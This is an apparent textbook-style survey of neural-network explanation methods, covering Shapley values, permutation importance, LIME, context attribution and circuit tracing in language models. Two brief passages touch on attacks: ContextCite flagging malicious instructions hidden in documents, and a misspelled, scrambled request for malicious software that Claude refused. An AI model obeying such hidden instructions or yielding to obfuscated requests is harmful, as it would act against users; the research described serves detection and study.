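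| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with no inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only in the row for x2 alone. Knowing x2 reveals x1, so the conditional version credits x2 with that information, although the model never uses x2.

Imperfect correlation moves credit in the same way. Chen and colleagues study the linear model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ, the conditional shares are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, while the marginal shares stay at 1, 2 and 3.

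Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers that go into the program. Characteristics may influence one another, but the program's inputs are separate causes of its output, and overwriting one leaves the rest unchanged. Marginal removal gives the expected output after an input is overwritten in this way. This requires no knowledge of causes in the world, but for the same reason it doesn't show what would happen if a loan applicant really earned more, since a higher income might change her other characteristics too.

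Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional version. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will default. If her income is unknown, the rules of probability require averaging the model's output over the incomes of applicants who share the remaining facts about her. They argue that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with this. Chen and colleagues add that if a bank leaves a sensitive characteristic out of its model, conditional values can still show that the model depends on it through correlated inputs, although they admit that a plain correlation analysis could show this too.

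The name SHAP covers both versions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional removal. To simplify the computation, they approximate these values by assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to marginal removal. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP values should have been defined with marginal removal in the first place, and they wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" the software by making it conditional. A published SHAP value is hard to interpret unless its author states which version the software computed.

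### Inputs the network never met

Marginal removal and permutation both combine values that may never occur together. Hooker and Mentch observe that if a dataset includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Training does not ensure sensible predictions on inputs so unlike the training data, so the importance score partly measures how the network extrapolates.

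In the copied-input example, where x2 always equals x1, the model 11x1 − 10x2 makes the same predictions on the data as the model x1. Shuffling x2 raises the mean squared error of the first model by 50 but doesn't change that of the second. The marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5 for the first model, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the second. These values describe each formula correctly, but the coefficients can't be determined from predictions on real data. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, because conditional removal evaluates a model only on input combinations that occur in the data.

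Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten inputs and a linear relationship, so they knew the correct ranking. When the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked them correctly. In a simpler simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same kind of data and found that the networks' predictions differed from each other much more in regions far from the data than in regions close to it.

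The size of the problem varies from model to model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-input simulation and again found inflated scores for the random forest, but not for its neural network. On 506 Boston housing records, the neural network's score for highway access was about four times as high with free shuffling as with restricted shuffling, though the ranking of the most important inputs held up.

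A regression with interaction terms did much worse on the housing data, even though it predicted held-out prices well (R² = 0.92). Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, while the variance of the prices was only 84. Its SHAP values were also implausible. For a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation included predictions as low as −1,000.

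Fixed replacement values, such as the black and grey baselines in the previous section, have the same problem. Another option is to blur part of a picture, but this removes only some of the information because, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes, broad shapes and colours remain.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is conditional removal, which draws replacements that fit the other inputs, but this requires estimating which values fit. If the inputs are continuous, hardly any rows match the retained values exactly. Computing Shapley values also requires an estimate for every subset of inputs. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for linear models with normally distributed inputs, but its estimates converge more slowly as the correlations between inputs grow.

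For permutation importance, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal scale, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the part they can't predict, and convert the result back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the inputs depend on one another the way normally distributed variables do. Real data may not meet this condition. On the housing data, the method cut the importance score for zoning from about 220 to 0.72. A second method with a similar guarantee cut it only to 54, so methods that restrict the shuffles can still give very different scores for the same input.

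Another remedy is to retrain the model without the input, or with a shuffled copy of it, and compare the errors. The model then makes predictions only on realistic data. But each input requires a new training run, which is impractical for a large network. The result also describes how well other models can do without the input, not how the original model uses it. Alternatively, a model can be trained from the start with some inputs missing, so that it learns to handle gaps, but this can't help explain a model that is already trained.

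Both conditional shuffling and retraining reduce the scores of correlated inputs. In the ten-input simulation, each correlated input has a true conditional importance of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the same coefficient when the inputs are independent. If two inputs are exact copies, both score 0, even if the output depends on nothing else. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing pairs of inputs and retraining, which takes 78 more training runs for the 13 inputs in the housing data.

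### Removing words from a prompt

A language model accepts text of any length, so we can simply delete a word. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deletes single words from a model's written reasoning and measures how much the next-token probabilities shift. A large shift alone doesn't show that the deleted word influenced what the model wrote next, because the shift may involve only tokens unrelated to that next word.

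Deleting part of an input can leave broken text. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) points out that replacing the part with a mask instead indicates to the model that something is there but hidden. Deletion and masking gave comparable results in that paper.

Several recent methods substitute plausible text instead. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4 to replace each word of an instruction with synonyms and related words, and also tries deleting it. This produced about nine altered prompts per word on average. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words of a text unchanged and has a language model rewrite the rest. Of the 20 rewritten versions, half are meant to keep the classifier's original label and half to change it. A linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then gives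 each word a score.

The table compares the scores with words that human annotators marked as important in 150 short texts. It gives the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (LIME) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Free paraphrase (LLiMe) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
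| Controlled rewriting (LIME-LLM) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Rewriting agreed with annotators clearly better than deletion did, and used one call to a large language model per explanation. But this agreement shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier. The method also selects words to rewrite that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. This selection may bring its scores closer to human judgment regardless of what the classifier does.

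A replacement also has effects of its own. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares omitting personal details from prompts with replacing them with made-up ones. For some kinds of request, the made-up details damaged the answer much more than the omissions did. For others, such as requests for help with a calculation, a made-up figure worked better because the model could still demonstrate the method. A score based on one replacement therefore measures the difference between the original word and its replacement, not the effect of removing the word.

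*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over every token in the model's vocabulary, rather than choosing a single replacement. The average weights each token by its probability in that position under the model, given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the original token to this average. This is a form of conditional removal in which the language model supplies the distribution.

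It also shares the drawback of conditional removal. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.8 with the original word and 0.2 with the only alternative. If the context makes the original word 10% likely, the average is 0.26 and the score is 1.12. If the context makes it 90% likely, the average is 0.74 and the score is only 0.08, although swapping the words would have the same effect on the response's probability in both cases.

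Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt began with the label "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score, meaning that other tokens there would have made the model's muddled response more likely. The model favored a token that suggested "Sentence", and changing the label to "Sentence" produced a clear and correct answer. This result is useful, but it comes from a single case. The method also takes a lot of compute, because an exact score requires running the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

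Shapley values are also difficult to apply to language models because these models usually generate text partly at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the Shapley value's guarantees assume a deterministic model and hold for only some ways of implementing it with a language model. For example, if v(S) changes each time the model runs, the credits for successive inputs may not add up to the total. Also, v(S) has to be a number, but the model's output is text. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) concludes that Shapley values still lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text generation.

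## Can a simpler model stand in for the network?

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, that is fitted to a network's outputs and read in the network's place. KernelSHAP, described in the previous section, fits a linear formula this way and uses its coefficients as scores. A global surrogate approximates the network over a whole population of inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it only near one input. Fitting either kind requires only the network's outputs, unlike the replacement models in the next section, which swap out parts of the network's interior.

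### An exact list of rules

We can rewrite the example network exactly in a readable form. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and for each combination of on and off units, the network follows one linear formula.

| Condition | Hidden units | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | both on | x1 + 3x2 − 2 |
| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | first on, second off | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | first off, second on | −x1 + x2 |
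| x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | both off | 0 |

This list gives the same output as the network for every input, but such lists soon become too long to read. A single layer of n ReLU units with d inputs can divide the input space into up to C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. The maximum is 4 regions for the example network but about 13 billion for 50 hidden units and 10 inputs, and further layers can divide the regions again. A readable surrogate therefore has to merge regions.

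### Trees that imitate a network

Some early methods for extracting rules from networks treated each hidden unit as a switch and listed the combinations of inputs that turned it on. The resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to understand, according to Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their own method from the mid-1990s, Trepan, ignores the hidden units and grows a decision tree from the network's answers:

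1. Have the network label all the training examples, replacing the true labels.
2. Find the branch where the tree has the most room to improve. This is the share of inputs that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Make up extra inputs that would reach this branch, and have the network label them too, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
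4. Add the question that best separates the labels. It can concern one input or take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. Repeat until each branch almost certainly contains one class, or the tree has 15 questions.

For a classifier, fidelity is usually the percentage of test cases on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. The table compares Trepan's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, fitted directly to the data.

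| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of Trepan tree | Fidelity of Trepan tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees. One advantage of imitating a network is that the network can label as many made-up examples as the tree needs, whereas real data run short in the lower branches. But Trepan draws each input's value separately, so the made-up examples can contain unrealistic combinations, as in marginal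 removal.

A tree can classify well and still explain the network poorly. On the promoter data, Trepan's tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are two classes, the accuracy and agreement rates imply that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors. It classified the other sequences correctly, so it can't show why the network got them wrong.

Distillation also trains one model on another's outputs. Its usual purpose is to compress the original and save computation, as Zhou, Hooker and Wang note in *S-LIME* (2021). The smaller model may be another neural network, which is no easier to interpret.

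### High fidelity and poor predictions

When the output is a number, fidelity is usually R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For a network f and a surrogate g,

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

A perfect imitation scores 1, and a surrogate that always returns the network's average output scores 0.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asked whether a surrogate with high fidelity also captures what makes a network predict well. In one test, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to the data.

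The surrogate's fidelity of 0.92 is 0.08 short of a perfect match, and that shortfall is about as large as the network's whole advantage over linear regression. The surrogate's score of 0.67 is harder to explain. If the network's errors have no linear pattern, least squares gives the same formula whether we fit it to the network's outputs or to the data, so the surrogate should have matched the regression. If all these scores came from the same data, a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That is hard to believe, so part of the gap between the surrogate and the regression probably comes from how the models were fitted and tested.

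In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and approximated it with a linear surrogate. In that range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. Among the top 10% of incomes, it was 0.086 smaller, because the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reflect this change.

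A surrogate meant to imitate the network should repeat the network's mistakes. Someone who wants to learn about house prices would do better to fit a simple model directly to the data, or to use one of the more flexible readable models described in a later section.

### LIME

It is easier to imitate a network near one input than everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method for doing so, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a text or a photograph, it works as follows:

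1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. Words disappear, and patches become grey or take on their average colour.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x, such as π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ, called the kernel width, determines how fast the weight shrinks.
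5. Choose a small number of parts, often ten or fewer, with a lasso regression. Then fit a linear formula g to those parts by minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For a table of numbers, LIME changes the values at random instead of removing them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any product review, so they knew which words mattered. Its explanations recovered more than 90% of these words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple classifiers, but it doesn't show how well a linear formula describes a deep network.

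They also showed that an explanation can reveal a bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

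### The neighbourhood is part of the answer

In the region around (2, 1), the example network follows the formula x1 + 3x2 − 2. The nearest boundary of this region is the line x1 = x2, about 0.71 from the point. If all the samples lie closer than that, a linear fit recovers the formula exactly. If the samples spread into other regions, the fit is a compromise between the formulas of those regions. The table shows the best linear fit to normally distributed samples around (2, 1).

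| Standard deviation of samples | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.92 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.16 | 0.89 |

(With samples like these, the coefficients equal SmoothGrad's averaged derivatives.)

Each row correctly summarises a different set of inputs. The coefficients can even change sign as the fit widens. At (0.5, 0.2), the coefficient of x1 is −1 in a very narrow fit but 0.25 when the standard deviation is 1. Someone who reports that x1 lowers the output there also has to say how large a change this holds for.

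Removing inputs instead of changing their values leads to the same difficulty. With zeros for the missing inputs, the example network returns 3 when both inputs of (2, 1) are present and 0 otherwise. If each removed input multiplies a copy's weight by t, the weighted fit gives each input a coefficient of 3/(1 + t). When t is close to 0, the coefficient is close to 3, the leave-one-out score. When t is 1, all copies count equally and the coefficient is 1.5, which equals the Shapley value here. LIME's kernel width sets t, so it determines which effect of removal the coefficients measure. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that choosing this width is especially hard when there are many inputs.

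A simple surrogate model can fit a neighbourhood well on average but poorly at its centre, as Burger found in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026). He trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 points close to its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic regression around each as a surrogate. Over the whole neighbourhood, the surrogates' squared error was 74% lower than that of a constant prediction. Within 0.3 of the point being explained, it was only 26% lower. Only 4.3% of the samples were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score.

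In a second experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions from census records, using different ways of sampling around each record. Shuffling some or all of the columns among similar records changed the top-ranked input in 16% to 20% of cases, while the surrogate's error on real neighbouring records stayed almost the same. LIME's standard sampling changed the top-ranked input in 90% of cases and made the error 2.7 times as large. This sampling differed from the other procedures in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

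For photographs, the colour that replaces a missing patch also affects the explanation. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight replacement colours on a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid". LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them, but it did when an image-generating network filled the gaps with realistic background. The filling had to extend a few pixels beyond each patch, because the generator could otherwise redraw the missing object from its leftover edges.

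### Linear surrogates of deep networks

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares how well linear formulas, ordinary decision trees and neural decision trees work as local surrogates for networks with four hidden layers. In a neural decision tree, the branches merge gradually instead of switching at a sharp threshold. The table gives each surrogate's average fidelity (R²) to the network on altered copies of the inputs.

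| Data | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

On six of the eight datasets, the linear formula missed more than 40% of the variation in the network's outputs. For California house prices it missed 70%, so its coefficients describe only a small part of what the network does in that neighbourhood of inputs.

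They also varied the number of hidden layers. The fidelity of linear surrogates fell most steeply as the networks grew, and with three or more hidden layers it was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to zero. Depth is not the only cause, since two of the linear surrogates in the table score above 0.86 even though all the networks there have four hidden layers. Fidelity probably declines because the output of a more complex network has more bends within the same neighbourhood. A narrower neighbourhood would raise the linear score, but the explanation would then cover only smaller changes to the input.

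Neural decision trees are more faithful on most of these datasets, but they are harder to read than a short list of coefficients. A user can still trace the main path through the tree, but when the branches are gradual, the other paths also contribute to the output.

### Repeated runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Zhou and colleagues ran it 20 times on one case and compared the five inputs that each run selected. They scored pairs of lists by dividing the number of inputs that both lists share by the number that appear in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

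For a random forest that classifies tumours from 30 measurements, the average overlap was 0.59, which corresponds to nearly four shared inputs out of five. For a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly values of 25 measurements, the overlap was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two explanations of the same prediction typically shared only one or two of their five inputs.

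Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report much better agreement, with their linear surrogates scoring at least 0.98 out of 1 on every dataset. But they compared full lists of coefficients, and small differences hardly affect that score. Their datasets also had at most 80 inputs, while the sepsis network had 600. When many inputs have similar coefficients, a list of the top five can change completely.

Using more copies reduces the randomness. Zhou and colleagues add copies until a statistical test indicates that another run would probably select the same inputs. With up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000, the overlap for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that LIME spends most of its time running the model, so adding copies is slow for large networks. It also doesn't change the choice of neighbourhood. In the fidelity comparison above, the linear surrogate for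 California house prices was almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.999, but its fidelity was only 0.30.

### Surrogates over the parts of a prompt

Language models often answer questions about documents that a user or a search tool has added to the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear surrogate to find which sentences in those documents led to a particular statement. The method repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences, with each sentence having a one-half probability of being kept, and computes the probability p that the model would still generate the original statement. It then fits a lasso regression to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear formula better than p does because it isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

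Each coefficient predicts how much deleting its sentence will lower the logit, and the sum of several coefficients predicts the effect of deleting all those sentences. In one example, 32 runs of the model were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Lasso sets most coefficients to zero, which works well when only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences mattered, and deleting both had nearly the same effect as the two separate deletions added together.

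*TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as a version of LIME that gives all the altered copies equal weight. Equal weighting helps when two sentences contain the same fact, as with the two smoke detectors in the opening section. Leave-one-out gives each detector a score of 0, but a linear fit to all four combinations gives each 0.5. The fit still wrongly predicts that deleting one detector would lower the output by 0.5, when the output would not change.

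Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on question answering and news summaries with two language models. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

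Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation or extend the method to longer inputs. ContextCite needs a new surrogate for every question, which takes 129 runs of the model in the comparison by *Jevidence* (2026). *Jevidence* instead trains one attribution model in advance and reuses it across questions. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores, partly by running a smaller language model in place of the original, but finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores. *TracLLM* found ContextCite's performance suboptimal on long documents. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite repeatedly to conversations in which a model acts over many turns, tracing a message to earlier messages and then tracing those to their own sources. This improved every measure for all four models tested, and each application took 64 runs.

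A low score can mean that a sentence is irrelevant, or that the model already knew the information in it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared models before and after extra training on texts that also appeared in their prompts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they ranked the passages of each prompt with both versions and measured the agreement between the rankings, where 1 means identical. Agreement was 0.42 for ContextCite and between 0.36 and 0.43 for three other methods, including AttriBoT and TracLLM.

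Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But ContextCite's scores are meant to predict the effect of deleting a passage, which may be small once the model knows the fact. The extra training may also have changed the model in other ways that affect the rankings. Still, someone checking an answer may discard a low-scoring passage that contains the evidence they need.

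## How much do the hidden units contribute, and can readable parts replace them?

The surrogates in the previous section imitate only a network's outputs. We can also divide an output among the hidden units to see where inside the network each input has its effect. In the example network the result is easy to interpret, because the first hidden unit measures how far x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and the second how far x1 exceeds x2. The hidden units of a large language model rarely have such clear meanings, so researchers have tried to replace them with parts that people can describe.

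### Conductance

Integrated Gradients gives each input a share of the output by following a straight line from the baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split each share further, according to the hidden unit that carries it. The conductance of unit h for input i is

Cond_i(h) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and both derivatives can change along the way. By the chain rule, adding up these products over all the units in a layer gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The conductances for one input therefore add up to its Integrated Gradients share, and all the conductances in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

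The first hidden unit has an output weight of 2 and is on for the last two-thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Since x1 changes by 2 along the line, the unit's conductance for x1 is 2 · (2/3) · 2 = 8/3. The second unit has an output weight of −1 and is on along the whole line.

| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Second hidden unit | −2 | 1 | −1 |
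| Total | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |

The bottom row repeats the Integrated Gradients shares. The rows above it show why x1's share is so small. x1 raises the output by 8/3 through the first unit and lowers it by 2 through the second, and its share reflects only the difference, 2/3.

Multiplying each unit's change by its output weight also gives the totals of 4 and −1, because both units feed straight into the final sum. In deeper networks, later layers can saturate, so the output no longer responds to a unit and multiplying the unit's value by the derivative gives 0. Conductance still credits the unit, because it includes the part of the line where the output was rising.

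Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that apply the same weights at different positions in a picture. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off important filters one at a time and recorded how far the score for the predicted label fell. This fall had a correlation of 0.79 with the filters' conductance, 0.07 with their activations, and 0.92 with their activations times their derivatives. The researchers argue that the test favours the last measure because switching off a single filter resembles taking a derivative. Switching off an average of 3.7 filters, chosen by conductance, changed the label.

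In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) found a faster way to compute conductance. They proved that a unit's total conductance equals Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path the units' values follow as the inputs move along the straight line. Software can therefore multiply each small change in the unit by the output's current derivative with respect to that unit and add up the results, without handling every input separately.

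They also tried a harder test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, setting many hidden units to their baseline values at once. In the second convolutional layer, summing the units' conductances predicted the change in output no better than multiplying each unit's change by its derivative. DeepLIFT's average error, with the RevealCancel rule in the later layers, was 43% smaller. Conductance divides the output exactly among the units, but the units' shares don't reliably predict how the output changes when some of them are set to baseline.

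### Hidden units with several meanings

A conductance of 4 is little use as an explanation if nobody knows what the unit responds to. In language models, many units respond to several unrelated things, such as a topic in one text and a punctuation habit in another. One proposed reason is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French.

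A single number can hold two features. Suppose a layer stores h = f1 − f2, where f1 and f2 are never negative and are usually zero. If f1 = 3 and f2 = 0, then h = 3, and a later layer can recover both values as ReLU(h) = 3 and ReLU(−h) = 0. If both features equal 3, then h = 0 and the later layer can't recover either. When the two features rarely occur together, the layer saves space and rarely loses information. A unit that carries h rises with one feature and falls with the other, so neither feature alone fully describes it. Shi and colleagues add that units can have mixed meanings even when the layer has enough room, because a network may spread each feature across several units.

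### Transcoders

In a transformer, layers of attention alternate with blocks of ordinary hidden units. A transcoder is a trained substitute for one of these blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it as a wider layer in which few elements are active at a time. If x is the block's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

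a = φ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·a + b_dec

Here φ is an activation function that returns zero for most elements. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature. "Feature" now means an element of the transcoder that its users hope will correspond to one property of the text. The feature's encoder weights determine what activates it, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the output. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y and limits how many features are active.

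A transcoder is still a layer of hidden units, but much wider and sparser than the one it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines one for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It replaces a layer's 9,728 hidden units with about 164,000 features, of which about 35 are active for an average token. The hope is that with so many features, each can specialise.

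Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the next tokens it makes more likely. A fitting name doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, a related tool that rebuilds a layer's values from a few active features instead of predicting the layer's output from its input. In that study, autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

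### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic combined such features into diagrams of how a language model reaches a particular next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer, but it can add to the output of the block at that layer and at every later layer.
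2. Replace every block of hidden units with the transcoder's reconstruction, and leave the attention layers in place. The result is the replacement model.
3. Adapt the replacement model to one prompt. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, also called attention patterns. Freeze these patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps. Wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the true output of a block, add the difference as a fixed error term.
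4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from node s to node t is the activation of s times the weight that connects them, A = a_s · w_s→t.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand and give each group a name.
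7. Change the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing attention and normalisation in the third step leaves the features' activation functions as the only nonlinear steps, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its activation function's input. The same pattern holds in the example network at (2, 1), where the edges into the first hidden unit are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, the bias adds −1, and the sum is 2. The edge from that unit to the output is 2 · 2 = 4. Each edge is a form of gradient times input for a single step, so it implies a comparison with zero activation.

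In one case, the 18-layer model was given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly continued with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths to this output, which run from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its first letter weakened.

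In another case, they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path carries the last digit, and others carry the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the tens digit and changed the last digit to that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Both kinds of path are probably real, since changing one mostly left the other intact, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

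### What frozen attention and error nodes leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but omits the step in which attention selects the earlier "Sally" because it followed the same word, "Aunt". When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to features that mark option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

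The error terms cause a different kind of gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show which words had led to the refusal. The request was unlike the transcoder's training text, so the reconstruction was probably poor there.

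Errors are considerable even on ordinary text. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter if the model's answer depends on one feature suppressing another. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer. Features for well-known people turn these off, so they don't appear in the graph.

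### Why agreement ranges from 50% to 98%

Before error terms are added, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This agreement rate is a form of fidelity, applied to a model with new internal parts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original model's prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, to exclude tokens that were too easy.

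*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement for four Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

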